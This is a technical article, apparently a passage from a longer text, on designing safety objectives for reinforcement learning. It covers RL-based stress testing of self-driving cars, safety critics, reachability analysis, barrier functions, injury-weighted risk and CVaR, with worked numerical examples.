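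*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generalizes this result. If the state carries enough information about past rewards to work out the objective, the usual convergence proofs for standard algorithms apply. Tracking a maximum takes only one extra number in the state. Storing every past reward would also be enough, but the state would grow with the length of the episode.

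Replacing the sum with a maximum in the usual recursive formula for estimating values can give wrong values when outcomes are random. In the example, this shortcut averages the first gamble to 6 before comparing it with the 6 in hand, so it values that choice at 6 instead of 9 and picks the other one. Veviurko and colleagues tested their method and the shortcut in a maze where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. Their method learned to reach the goal, while the shortcut gave very inconsistent results. Even if the factory robot always reacts in the same way, the shortcut is still unreliable there because PPO chooses the worker's actions partly at random during training.

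Standard agents loitered in a similar way in their maze experiments. When they placed rewards at intervals along the route, these agents tended to settle in a rewarded cell instead of going on to the goal. An agent credited with the highest reward it has reached loses nothing by moving on. The task was to reach a goal rather than find failures, but the incentive is the same. With the sign reversed, a maximum over time can also track the worst safety margin of an agent learning to be safe.

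### An advantage over chance that disappeared

In 2023, Haq, Shin and Briand reported that MORLOT, their testing method based on reinforcement learning, found more violations than random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in the CARLA driving simulator. The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car. The tester could adjust a vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and it had four hours to make TransFuser violate six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the vehicle in front. For most requirements, the tester's reward was the inverse of the distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 once it caused one.

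In the published code, they found a setting that changed how the program detected collisions. In the original comparison, the program used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT but only measured distances between objects for random testing. In many collisions, the measured distance stayed slightly above zero, so the program didn't count them. These are the average numbers of violations over 20 repetitions:

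| Route | MORLOT | Random, same detection | Random, original detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When detection was equal, the advantage disappeared. Giamattei and colleagues also found that MORLOT learned so little because it kept its value estimates in a table with one row for each state, and a state consisted of 19 mostly continuous numbers. It hardly ever encountered the same state twice, so what it learned in one row was almost never useful again. After finding the easy violations, it also tended to spend the rest of its time on making the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. The requirement to avoid these objects offered high rewards for closeness but was very hard to violate.

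The researchers then built a tester that used a neural network (a method called DQN) instead of the table and targeted only collisions with the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes. On the left-turn route, it caused significantly fewer, even though it brought the two vehicles closer together over time.

The left-turn result comes from the distance reward. The tester learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the car under test, which raised the reward at every step but rarely led to a crash. Random testing mostly left the front vehicle going straight, so on this route it hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped with its tail in the lane, where the car under test failed to avoid it. On the straight route, the new tester caused more collisions than random testing, but the average distance between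 the vehicles was no shorter. Shorter distances and more collisions occurred together only on the right turn.

A larger collision reward would not have helped much, because a tester that has seen hardly any collisions learns mainly from the small rewards it gets at every step. The collision reward was already large relative to those. At 1 m, this tester would have needed a million undiscounted steps to earn as much as from one collision, compared with 272 for the factory worker. Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding an estimate of collision probability that also accounts for speeds and positions.

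More elaborate metrics can mislead a tester too. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) rewarded a tester with the inverse of time to collision, plus 100 for a crash. The tester controlled another vehicle, the weather and the time of day around a simulated car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. It produced fog so dense that Apollo couldn't read a traffic light and stopped, so there was no crash. The reward formula also uses the absolute value of the relative speed, so two vehicles moving apart can score as highly as two approaching each other.

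The fog result may still have been worth finding, since a car that stops abruptly in traffic can cause an accident. When the tester controlled only the other vehicle's speed, it had that vehicle wait until Apollo was right behind and then reverse into it. It is debatable whether Apollo was at fault in this collision.

### Looking for the most likely failure

Almost any car will crash if everyone around it behaves absurdly, so *adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Engineers first used the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents it as a way to find failures in simulation without simplifying the scenario. The tester treats the simulator as a black box. It chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in the car's sensors, and observes whether a failure occurs.

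Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, give the aim as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), provided that s_t is a failure,

where s stands for states, a for the tester's actions, and P for the probability of the whole sequence. The corresponding reward at each step is

- 0 on reaching a failure;
- minus infinity if time runs out without one;
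- the logarithm of the probability of the latest action otherwise.

(The printed formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward unlikely actions, but the text makes clear that they should cost more.)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total is the most likely one. Suppose one crash requires ten actions with a probability of 0.1 each, for a total of about −23. Another requires one rare sensor error with a probability of 0.001 and nine ordinary actions with a probability of 0.9 each, for a total of about −7.9. The tester selects the second crash because its total is higher.

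This gives engineers a better idea of which failures to fix first, if the assumed probabilities are realistic. It doesn't show how often the car will crash, because that depends on all the ways it could crash, not just the most likely one.

In practice, a large finite penalty replaces minus infinity, and the tester also receives a penalty based on how far each action lies from the expected one, allowing for its usual variation. Neither penalty helps the tester find a first failure. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely actions, so penalizing those actions can steer the tester away from failures. Designers therefore often add a distance heuristic, which reduces the final penalty if the pedestrian ends up closer to the car.

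### Searching without the distance heuristic

Koren and Kochenderfer tested whether they could do without it. In their simulation, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, and the tester controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. They compared three search methods:

- PPO, which gradually adjusts a policy;
- Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of action sequences and explores the promising branches more often;
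- Go-Explore, which stores the points it has reached, returns to a promising one by repeating the same actions, and explores at random from there.

| Scenario | Distance heuristic | PPO | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 50 steps | yes | found failures | found failures | found failures |
| Medium, 50 steps | no | none | found failures | found failures |
| Hard, 100 steps | no | none | none | found failures |

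In the easy scenario, PPO found the most likely failure of the three methods. In the medium scenario, tree search found failures that were more likely than those Go-Explore found. The hard scenario covered the same five seconds as the medium one but divided them into twice as many decisions. In that scenario, only Go-Explore found any failures within each method's limit of 100 iterations.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the heuristic. The pedestrian also started 4 m from the car's lane in the easy scenario and 6 m away in the others, and the easy scenario was set up so that even average behaviour led to a collision. PPO's failure in the medium scenario could therefore be due to the missing heuristic, the longer walk or both. Comparing the medium and hard scenarios is cleaner, since they differed only in the number and length of the steps.

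Once a method had found a failure, a second stage made it more likely. This stage trained a new policy from near the end of the failing sequence and gradually moved the starting point back to the beginning. It improved the result of every method that had found a failure, which suggests using Go-Explore to find a first failure and PPO to refine it, instead of relying on a distance reward to do both. However, Go-Explore needs a simulator that always responds to the same actions in exactly the same way.

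A tester without the distance reward may find crashes that the reward would steer another tester away from, as in the left-turn scenario. The factory's engineers could run both testers and a random one, and count collisions the same way for all three.

### Which failures should count

Even the most likely collision may not be the system's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that ordinary adaptive stress testing often produced crashes the car couldn't avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. They changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the car had broken the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety for more than a set fraction of the episode.

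They then sampled 1,000 action sequences from each tester and examined the crashes. With the original reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of crash. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly at some point before every crash, and in most cases for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor errors caused the car to keep driving as a pedestrian walked out in front of it. Corso and colleagues warn that the acceleration, braking and reaction time figures in the rules affect which failures the tester finds.

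*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to a vehicle trained to cause crashes on a simulated two-lane road. The vehicle receives a bonus of 30 for a *valid* crash, one in which it left the car under test a safe distance to react, and a small penalty for an invalid crash, such as one after cutting in too close. It also receives up to 1 at every step for being closer than the safe distance.

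An episode lasts at most 40 steps, so staying almost in contact throughout could earn nearly 40 without discounting, more than the bonus. But the adversary trained with a discount factor of 0.95. Delaying an available bonus by one step then reduces its value by 1.5 and adds at most 1 in other reward, so the adversary gains nothing by waiting if a valid crash is within reach. The second stage of *Dynasto*, a search over starting positions and speeds, uses the undiscounted total, so it lacks this protection.

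Under the same testing budget, the adversary that earned the bonus only for valid crashes found more of them than an earlier one that earned reward for every crash. The earlier adversary did worse than even a search that fixed all the adversary's actions in advance. Varying the starting conditions afterwards raised the number of valid failures by another 60% to 70%. The final count applied the same validity rules to all methods, although the earlier adversary hadn't trained with those rules.

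Humeniuk and colleagues checked their rules against 50 scenarios that people had labelled, but the rules discard every crash in which the other driver cuts in too close, which real drivers often do. A car that could have avoided such a crash but didn't has a fault worth fixing, even if the other driver is to blame. Likewise, a worker who carelessly steps out in front of the factory robot may be at fault and still lose a foot. The specification should exclude only crashes that no reasonable controller could have prevented, rather than every crash that someone else caused.

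Some tests are designed to put pressure on the car without causing a crash. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the adversary receives a reward of -1 for a collision at low intensity and +1 at high intensity. The low-intensity setting tests how the car handles pressure from another driver, which it is likely to meet far more often than an attempt to hit it.

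### Finding different failures

A tester that has found one reliable way to cause a crash has little incentive to look for another. Corso and colleagues added a reward for crashes whose paths differed from those already found. But two paths can differ by several metres and still expose the same fault.

*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward for each of three accident types: collisions during left lane changes, collisions during right lane changes, and rear-end collisions. For each type, the language model GPT-4o wrote several reward programs, and a person chose the best one after watching the results. Three training runs with these rewards found all three types, or close to it, in nearly every setting, while three runs with a single hand-written reward usually found one or two.

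This comparison gives the new method an advantage, because each of its runs aimed at a different type from a predefined list. It couldn't have looked for a fourth type that wasn't on the list. The method also worked much better on a simulated motorway than at a roundabout, where the target accident occurred in fewer than 25% of episodes whichever reward the tester used. In some roundabout settings, the hand-written reward did better.

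Rewarding danger can also produce accidents other than the intended kind. In one motorway test of left lane changes, 62% of recorded episodes were what Qiu and colleagues call ineffective accidents, and only 37% were the intended kind. They trained a second reward to prefer the intended accidents to all others. Combining it with the first raised the success rate to 89%.

Another approach searches for likely failures and variety at the same time. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best test scenarios. It found up to 83% more unique failures in a self-driving task, and up to 40% more in a parking task, than an earlier tool that looked only for failures.

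However, "unique" can mean simply that no two failures are near-copies. Humeniuk and colleagues removed near-duplicates and still had about 200 failures for each car they tested. When they grouped these by the order of events, such as a lane change followed by braking, they found only about 12 patterns. *DreamTest* (2026) likewise reports the number of new failures separately from the number of distinct failure behaviours, since many slightly different scenarios can produce the same behaviour.

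The number of kinds of crash can't be compared across studies, because it depends on how the researchers sort the crashes. Huck and colleagues defined their nine types by hand, while the 12 patterns come from a clustering program tuned on about 100 scenarios that people had already sorted into seven groups. Within a study, the number of kinds is more useful than the raw number of crashes, because 200 collisions at the same blind corner may all have the same cause.

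## Replacing the metric with an estimate of whether harm will follow

Suppose a robot has to cross a slope above a drop and can take either of two ten-step routes. One is a dry ledge 1 m from the edge, where the chance of falling is 0.1% per step. The other is an icy path 3 m from the edge, where the chance is 2% per step. The chance of falling at some point is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, on the ledge and 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, on the icy path. But any metric based on distance alone rates the ledge as more dangerous. For example, the exponential formula with k = 1 m gives 0.37 for the ledge and 0.05 for the icy path.

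The metric fails because it scores where the robot is now, while the danger depends on what happens next. Researchers have therefore tried training robots on forecasts, either of the probability that the robot will reach a harmful state or of the smallest safety margin it will have along the way.

### The probability of reaching harm

The designer first marks certain states as failures, such as having fallen. Let c be 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. If an episode ends at the first failure, the probability q of ever failing from state s is

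q(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × average of q(s′),

where s′ is the next state. The average covers both chance and the actions that the robot's policy might choose. With one step of the icy path left, q is 0.02. With two steps left, it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396, and with ten steps left it is 0.18.

A *safety critic* is a neural network that learns this number from experience. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) describes an early one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains its critic on recorded steps. For each step, the program computes a target, which is 1 if the state is a failure and otherwise γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state and action. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared gap between its estimate and the target. After a fall, the estimate rises first for the step just before it, then for the step before that, and so on,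 so the critic can learn to signal risk in states where nothing bad has happened yet.

A discount factor γ below 1 limits how far back the warning spreads, but the estimate is then no longer a probability. With γ at 0.9, the icy crossing scores 11% and the ledge 0.6%, but a certain fall 50 steps ahead scores only 0.5%. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) points out that a low value can mean either that harm is unlikely or that it is far off.

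### Why the estimate changes with the policy

The probability of harm depends on what the robot will do next. If its policy is to leave the icy path for gravel after two steps, its chance of falling is 4% instead of 18%. A critic that was accurate for an earlier policy may therefore be wrong about the current one.

Thananjeyan and colleagues used two policies. A task policy proposes each action, and if the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and selects actions to lower the estimate. They trained the critic on the behaviour of the two policies combined, because the robot's actions come from both.

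The probability can also jump when the policy changes. Suppose the robot values the ledge at 10.00 and the ice at 9.99. A tiny update can reverse that order and raise the chance of falling from 1% to 18%. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that, because of these jumps, the usual convergence argument doesn't cover a policy and a safety estimate that are learned together. They update the safety estimate much faster than the values that determine the policy, so that the estimate can adjust as the policy changes. *EigenSafe* (2025), another method for estimating the probability of staying safe, may overestimate the safety of some areas until the policy settles.

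### The worst margin still achievable

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, works with a margin instead of a probability. The designer writes a function g(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in failures, such as the distance to the nearest worker. The value V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as possible from now on. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the recursion:

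V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) },

where the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. Replacing it with the action the policy would take gives the worst margin under that policy.

Suppose the factory robot is driving at 2 m/s down a narrow aisle towards a stationary worker. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop. From 3 m away it can stop with 1 m to spare, so V is 1. From 1.5 m away its current margin is still positive, but V is negative because it can no longer stop in time.

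The recursion takes a minimum instead of a sum, so a long time in open space can't offset a collision. Similarly, a testing agent credited with its highest risk score gains nothing by repeating near misses.

The recursion is hard to learn from in this form. A robot parked 3 m from a worker stays in the same state, so its value has to satisfy V = min{3, V}. The right answer is 3, but −5 also satisfies the equation, and a learner that starts at −5 would never correct it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this by adding a discount:

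V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max V(s′) }.

Now 3 is the only solution for the parked robot. In general, a full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, and used the method on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

The discount also changes what V means. Suppose the margin will stay at 3 m for N steps, after which an unavoidable collision permanently lowers it to −0.5 m. The discounted value is then 3 − 3.5γ^N. With γ at 0.99, this is negative only if the collision is at most 15 steps away. At 16 steps the collision is still unavoidable, but V is positive. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some earlier discounted forms for altering the meaning of the value in this way, and proposes one that preserves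 the correct boundary between safe and unsafe states.

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that learned values can be badly wrong on complicated robots. They trained Fisac and colleagues' version to predict whether a walking humanoid robot would lose its balance or be hit by a ball. In simulation, it rated 49% to 60% of the states that led to a failure as safe, depending on the task. On recordings from a real robot, the figures were 45% and 72%.

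Chen and colleagues blame learning from one step at a time, because each update carries information about a failure back only one step. Their method learns from the worst margin over a longer stretch of the recording, whose length varies at random. It reduced the share of doomed states missed to between 0.2% and 6.5% in simulation and to 20% and 31% on the real robot. When they set it to look only one step ahead, it did about as badly in simulation as the older version. The error rates on the real robot are still too high for a factory to rely on the method alone.

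### Barrier functions and scores for rules

A *control barrier function* limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, and permits only actions for which

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s),

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and h is 1 m, the next step can use up at most 10 cm. At 10 cm it can use up at most 1 cm, so h never drops below zero.

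Distance minus stopping distance is a better choice for h than distance alone, which may leave a fast robot close to a worker with no action that obeys the rule. For the robot 3 m from the worker, this again gives 1 m. Finding a suitable function for a complicated robot is difficult, so researchers train networks to represent one. Chen and colleagues warn that training usually enforces the rule only in the states it samples, so a guarantee requires separate verification. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) called learning a barrier function online from reachability estimates an open challenge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines the approaches with a critic that predicts the probability of staying safe for a set number of steps and is shaped to behave like a barrier function.

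*Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about time, such as "always stay at least 2 m from workers" and "eventually get within 0.5 m of the drop-off point". A *robustness score* measures the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. The score for an "always" rule is the lowest margin during the run, and the score for an "eventually" rule is the highest. When two rules are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two. If a robot never comes closer than 2.4 m to a worker, it scores 0.4 on the first rule. If it gets within 0.2 m of the drop-off point, it scores 0.3 on the second, so its combined score is 0.3. A negative combined score would mean that the robot broke at least one rule.

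This lets designers express requirements that a single distance can't capture, such as stopping within a second of a worker entering the aisle. But a rule that combines metres and seconds needs a way to convert between them, and the score can depend on a single moment of the run. The score also describes a completed run, so a robot has to learn to predict it in order to act on it in advance.

### Comparisons with hand-made penalties

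In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the forecast by itself. They trained simulated cars to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road and return to their lane. All the cars used the same learning algorithm, but the safety cost was based on a learned reachability value for ten of them and on the car's current margin for the other ten.

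None of the 20 cars hit the obstacle. All ten cars trained on the reachability cost completed the manoeuvre, compared with seven of the ten trained on the present margin. Leaving the road or turning too far off course counted as a failure, so some of these failures may well matter for safety. But if the two costs were equally good, all three failures would still occur in the present-margin group about one time in ten. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that looking ahead prevents collisions.

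Other experiments suggest that how the robot uses the forecast matters a great deal. In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their two-policy method with five earlier safe-learning methods in six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. One of the five subtracted a penalty from the reward at each violation, and another subtracted the critic's estimate. The researchers scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. Their method scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best. Four of the five earlier methods used the same critic with the same early training, so most of the advantage must come from handing control to a separate recovery policy.

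Rao and colleagues made a similar comparison on 11 simulated tasks, most of which required a robot to move fast without breaking a speed limit. Their method learns a single policy whose value for each action is capped by a forecast of the safety margin. Over 1,500 test runs per task, its average safety cost was never above 0.03, while a standard method with a cost limit of zero averaged between 0.25 and 153, depending on the task. A separate safety filter, which overrides the task policy near the boundary of the safe region, was almost as safe on most tasks but earned less reward than the single policy on 10 of the 11. On one hopping task, the filter earned 1,170 and the single policy earned 3,267. The filter also used a forecast, so the difference comes from building the forecast into the policy.

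Simsir and colleagues used a simpler method, subtracting a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward at every step. Because this penalty depends on the level of risk rather than on changes in it, it can change which policy is best. It also counts each future violation once for every step that leads up to it. They proved that the total penalty, before the multiplier is applied, lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ_c/γ) times the discounted number of future violations, where γ is the discount for rewards and γ_c is the smaller discount for risk. If these are 0.99 and 0.9, the total can be anywhere from 1 to 11 times that number. The multiplier rises and falls with the measured cost, which corrects the overall level of the penalty but not the differences between situations.

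On several of ten simulated tasks, the method had far fewer violations than a version trained on reward alone and five other safe-learning methods. The experiment didn't include a distance penalty, so it doesn't show whether predicted risk works better than one.

### What designers still write by hand

A forecast still relies on a proxy, because someone has to decide what it forecasts. Jiang and colleagues' margin combines the overlap between two rectangles, which stand for the car and the obstacle, with a formula for how close the car is to skidding. They chose scaling factors to make the two comparable. A forecast of collisions also misses the harms that time to collision misses, such as a gearbox falling off the robot.

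Defenders of these methods can reply that listing failures is easier than writing a formula for danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a yes-or-no label for this reason. Most people can agree that a robot has hit someone, even if they disagree about how dangerous a distance of 1.4 m is. Reachability does use a formula for the margin, but without discounting, the sign of V depends only on where the margin is negative. Two designers who agree on what counts as a failure therefore get the same boundary between safe and unsafe, even if they measure the distance to failure differently.

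This reply works well for yes-or-no labels, but discounting weakens it for margins. In the earlier example, where the margin stayed at 3 m until the collision, V gave a warning 15 steps ahead. If the designer caps the margin at 0.5 m, the warning comes 68 steps ahead for the same robot and the same collision. Rao and colleagues also have to multiply the margin by a large factor for their guarantee to hold. Very large factors can make the calculations unstable, so they recommend tuning the factor as high as is practical.

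In other cases, the forecast is itself a prediction of a hand-made metric. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, trained a network to map the risk from traffic that a car can't see, such as a vehicle behind a lorry at a junction. The labels came from a formula that adds up the density of possible traffic and the number of possible collisions, with weights chosen by the researchers. A planner, not a reinforcement learner, then slowed the car where the map showed high risk. These are the results in 100 recorded scenes:

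| Planner | Minimum time to collision | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 1.38 |
| Predicts the paths of hidden vehicles | 4.32 s | 1.24 |
| Sets a speed limit from reachability | 4.37 s | 0.30 |
| Uses the learned risk map | 7.72 s | 0.68 |

The risk map did best on time to collision, but the reachability planner did better on the risk score, which comes from the same formula as the map's training labels. Jia and colleagues suggest that the reachability planner scored well by driving slowly, because the score multiplies risk by speed. Both metrics are hand-made, so these results don't show which planner would injure fewer people.

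### Where failures are rare

A safety critic needs examples of failure, so it is limited by the same lack of collisions as a collision penalty. In a training run without collisions, the critic's only training targets are its own discounted predictions, which shrink towards zero everywhere.

Errors of this kind are worse in a safety critic than in an ordinary value estimate. If a robot overvalues every action by the same amount, it still picks the best one. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes this point about learning from fixed recordings, and warns that underestimating the cost can produce an unsafe policy. A robot that compares predicted risk with a threshold needs accurate risk values as well as the correct ranking of actions.

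One remedy is to supply failures on purpose. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the critic on 20,000 recorded steps that included violations. It still did well with 1,000 steps, but much worse with no early training. The factory can't collect collisions with workers the way a lab can topple blocks, so its examples would have to come from simulation or from tests with dummies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* stores unsafe examples separately and keeps replaying them, so that the critic doesn't forget them as failures become rarer.

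*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proposes another remedy, which is to deliberately overestimate the probability of failure. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) is more selective and adds caution only where the critic has little evidence. Its critic also estimates its own uncertainty, and a recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. In two simulated tasks and a real one, plugging in a USB connector, *SEVI* had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based methods that act on predicted risk alone. Shithil and Liu don't promise zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

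The safety policy also has to take over early enough. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) examined failures in a task where a moving cart must balance a pole. All of them happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means the switch came too late. Just before a typical failure, several critics trained for the same job disagreed sharply, so their disagreement might have served as an earlier warning. The safety policies also varied a lot. One led to no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

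### When the worst case rules out useful work

A robot that plans for the worst case can use neither the ledge nor the icy path, so it stays where it is. A slip is possible on both, so the worst margin is negative on both, whether the chance of slipping is 0.1% or 2%. Similarly, if a worker might walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction, then in five seconds they could be anywhere within 7.5 m, which would close many aisles to a robot that can't stop quickly. Jia and colleagues argue that reachability methods overestimate the risk from hidden traffic because they ignore how traffic usually moves.

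A designer can restrict the worst case to plausible events. Ruling out slips on dry rock would let the robot use the ledge while still keeping it off the ice. But someone has to decide which events are plausible, and the robot then treats all other events as impossible.

Averaging the margin over chance has the opposite fault. If the margin is 3 m after a safe step and −5 m after a fall, a step on the ice with a 2% chance of a fall averages 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 5 = 2.84 m, which looks safe. Rao and colleagues' recursion averages over chance and takes the worst case only over disturbances that an opponent chooses. Their safety proof avoids the problem by assuming that any action with some chance of leaving the safe region gets a clearly negative value.

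The probability of harm suits this example better because it distinguishes the 1% from the 18% and lets the designer decide how much risk to accept. With accurate estimates and a limit of 5%, the robot would take the ledge. Discounted estimates can still be too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared discounted estimates of the chance of reaching a goal safely with the true probabilities, and needed a correction factor to make the estimates less conservative.

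## Representing severity, rare extremes and harm compared with not acting

A robot with a 5% chance of bruising a worker's arm and one with a 5% chance of crushing a worker's foot are equally likely to cause harm, so a forecast of that probability rates them the same. Designers have to account for severity to tell them apart. Scoring danger at each step and training on the average also hides whether the harm is concentrated in a few disasters, and whether anyone ended up worse off than they would have been without the robot.

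### Multiplying probability by injury

The usual way to add severity is

risk = probability of a collision × expected injury.

An *injury-risk curve* supplies the second factor. It gives the probability of an injury for each Δv, the change in velocity that the collision causes. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), researchers generally fit such curves to accident data by logistic regression, which produces an S-shape like

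probability of injury = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 0.5Δv)).

With these made-up coefficients, the probability is 1.8% at 2 m/s and 73% at 12 m/s. A 10% chance of the slow collision carries a risk of 0.0018, and a 1% chance of the fast one carries 0.0073, about four times as much.

The impact speed is usually uncertain, and putting the average speed into the injury curve gives the wrong answer. If 2 and 12 m/s are equally likely, the probability of injury is about 37%, but the curve gives only 18% at the average of 7 m/s. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) instead averages the severity over the other road user's possible positions, headings and speeds.

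Pricing injuries lets the designer add up different kinds of harm. Suppose a collision with the factory robot has a 1% chance of killing the worker and a 20% chance of breaking the worker's foot. With death priced at the $11.6 million value of a statistical life mentioned earlier, and a broken foot at a notional $50,000, the expected cost is $126,000 per collision. If one delivery in 100,000 ends in a collision, that comes to $1.26 per delivery, which is most of the $2 the factory makes on it.

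### Whose injury counts

A collision changes the velocity of the lighter party more. When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s and the two move on together, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The risk term in *BAP-SRL* (2026), a method for driving through junctions, multiplies collision probability by the velocity change of the learner's own car. At the same collision probability, that term would be far smaller for hitting the pedestrian than for hitting a lorry, so it would understate the harm to the pedestrian. A separate cost for any collision partly makes up for this.

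Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car on the risk to everyone. They used 1,300 recorded traffic scenes for training and 75 others for testing. For each possible collision along the planned path, their program multiplies the probability by an injury curve, once for the car and once for the other party, and keeps the highest value for each. Their "ethical" cost is a weighted sum of three terms:

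- the average risk over everyone in the scene;
- the average difference in risk between any two of them;
- the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car. In both versions, a multiplier pushes the total cost towards a set limit. These are the average risks in the test scenes at the strictest limit, with a car trained without any such cost for comparison:

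| Training cost | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Even the selfish car put others at far less risk than the car without a risk cost, since avoiding a collision usually protects both parties. The ethical cost can reduce the risk to others further, but less reliably. When Li and Okhrin removed either of two components from their learning method, the ethical car put others at more risk than the selfish one in five of six comparisons. They attribute such reversals to ineffective training. One of the components replays surprising moments more often, which helps because the risk cost is close to zero most of the time.

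The ethical cost can also fall without anybody becoming safer. Suppose a pedestrian's risk is 0.05 and the car's is 0.01, so the average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.04. If the car raises its own risk to 0.03 without helping the pedestrian, the average rises to 0.04 but the difference falls to 0.02. With equal weights, their sum falls from 0.07 to 0.06. Adding eight distant cars at no risk to the original case would lower the average from 0.03 to 0.006, although the pedestrian's risk would still be 0.05.

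The test scores come from the same risk formula as the training cost, so they can't reveal dangers that the formula misses. For example, the program sets the collision probability to zero unless the car's outline overlaps the other party's outline at its *expected* position. A pedestrian predicted to stop 10 cm from the car therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk, however uncertain the prediction is.

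### The worst few episodes

Suppose policy A causes 10 units of harm in every episode, while policy B causes 900 units in one episode out of 100 and none in the others. B has the lower average harm, 9 units, so ordinary training selects it. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction of episodes. In the worst 5 episodes out of 100, B causes 900 units once and none four times, an average of 180. A still averages 10, so a designer who compares the policies on their worst 5% of episodes would choose A.

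The rarer the harm, the smaller the fraction has to be. If B's disaster happened once in 10,000 episodes, its worst 5% would average only 1.8, and B would look safer than A. B would look more dangerous only if the designer averaged less than the worst 0.9%. But *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size for CVaR as the chosen fraction times the number of episodes. At 0.9%, 10,000 episodes give an effective sample of 90, and on average only one of those 90 contains the disaster.

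*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the common training method. It runs a batch of episodes, finds the return that separates the worst 5% from the rest, and makes the actions in those worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return fell below that threshold. It discards the other 950 episodes in a batch of 1,000, so a robot that happens to find an excellent route learns nothing from it. Earlier researchers named this problem "blindness to success".

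Training can also stall completely. If an untrained robot crashes in 8% of its episodes and every crash gives the same return, the worst 5% of episodes are all equally bad. None falls below the threshold, so the update is zero.

An equivalent formula offers a way round some of this. For costs and a worst fraction α,

CVaR = the minimum over y of [y + average of max(cost − y, 0) / α].

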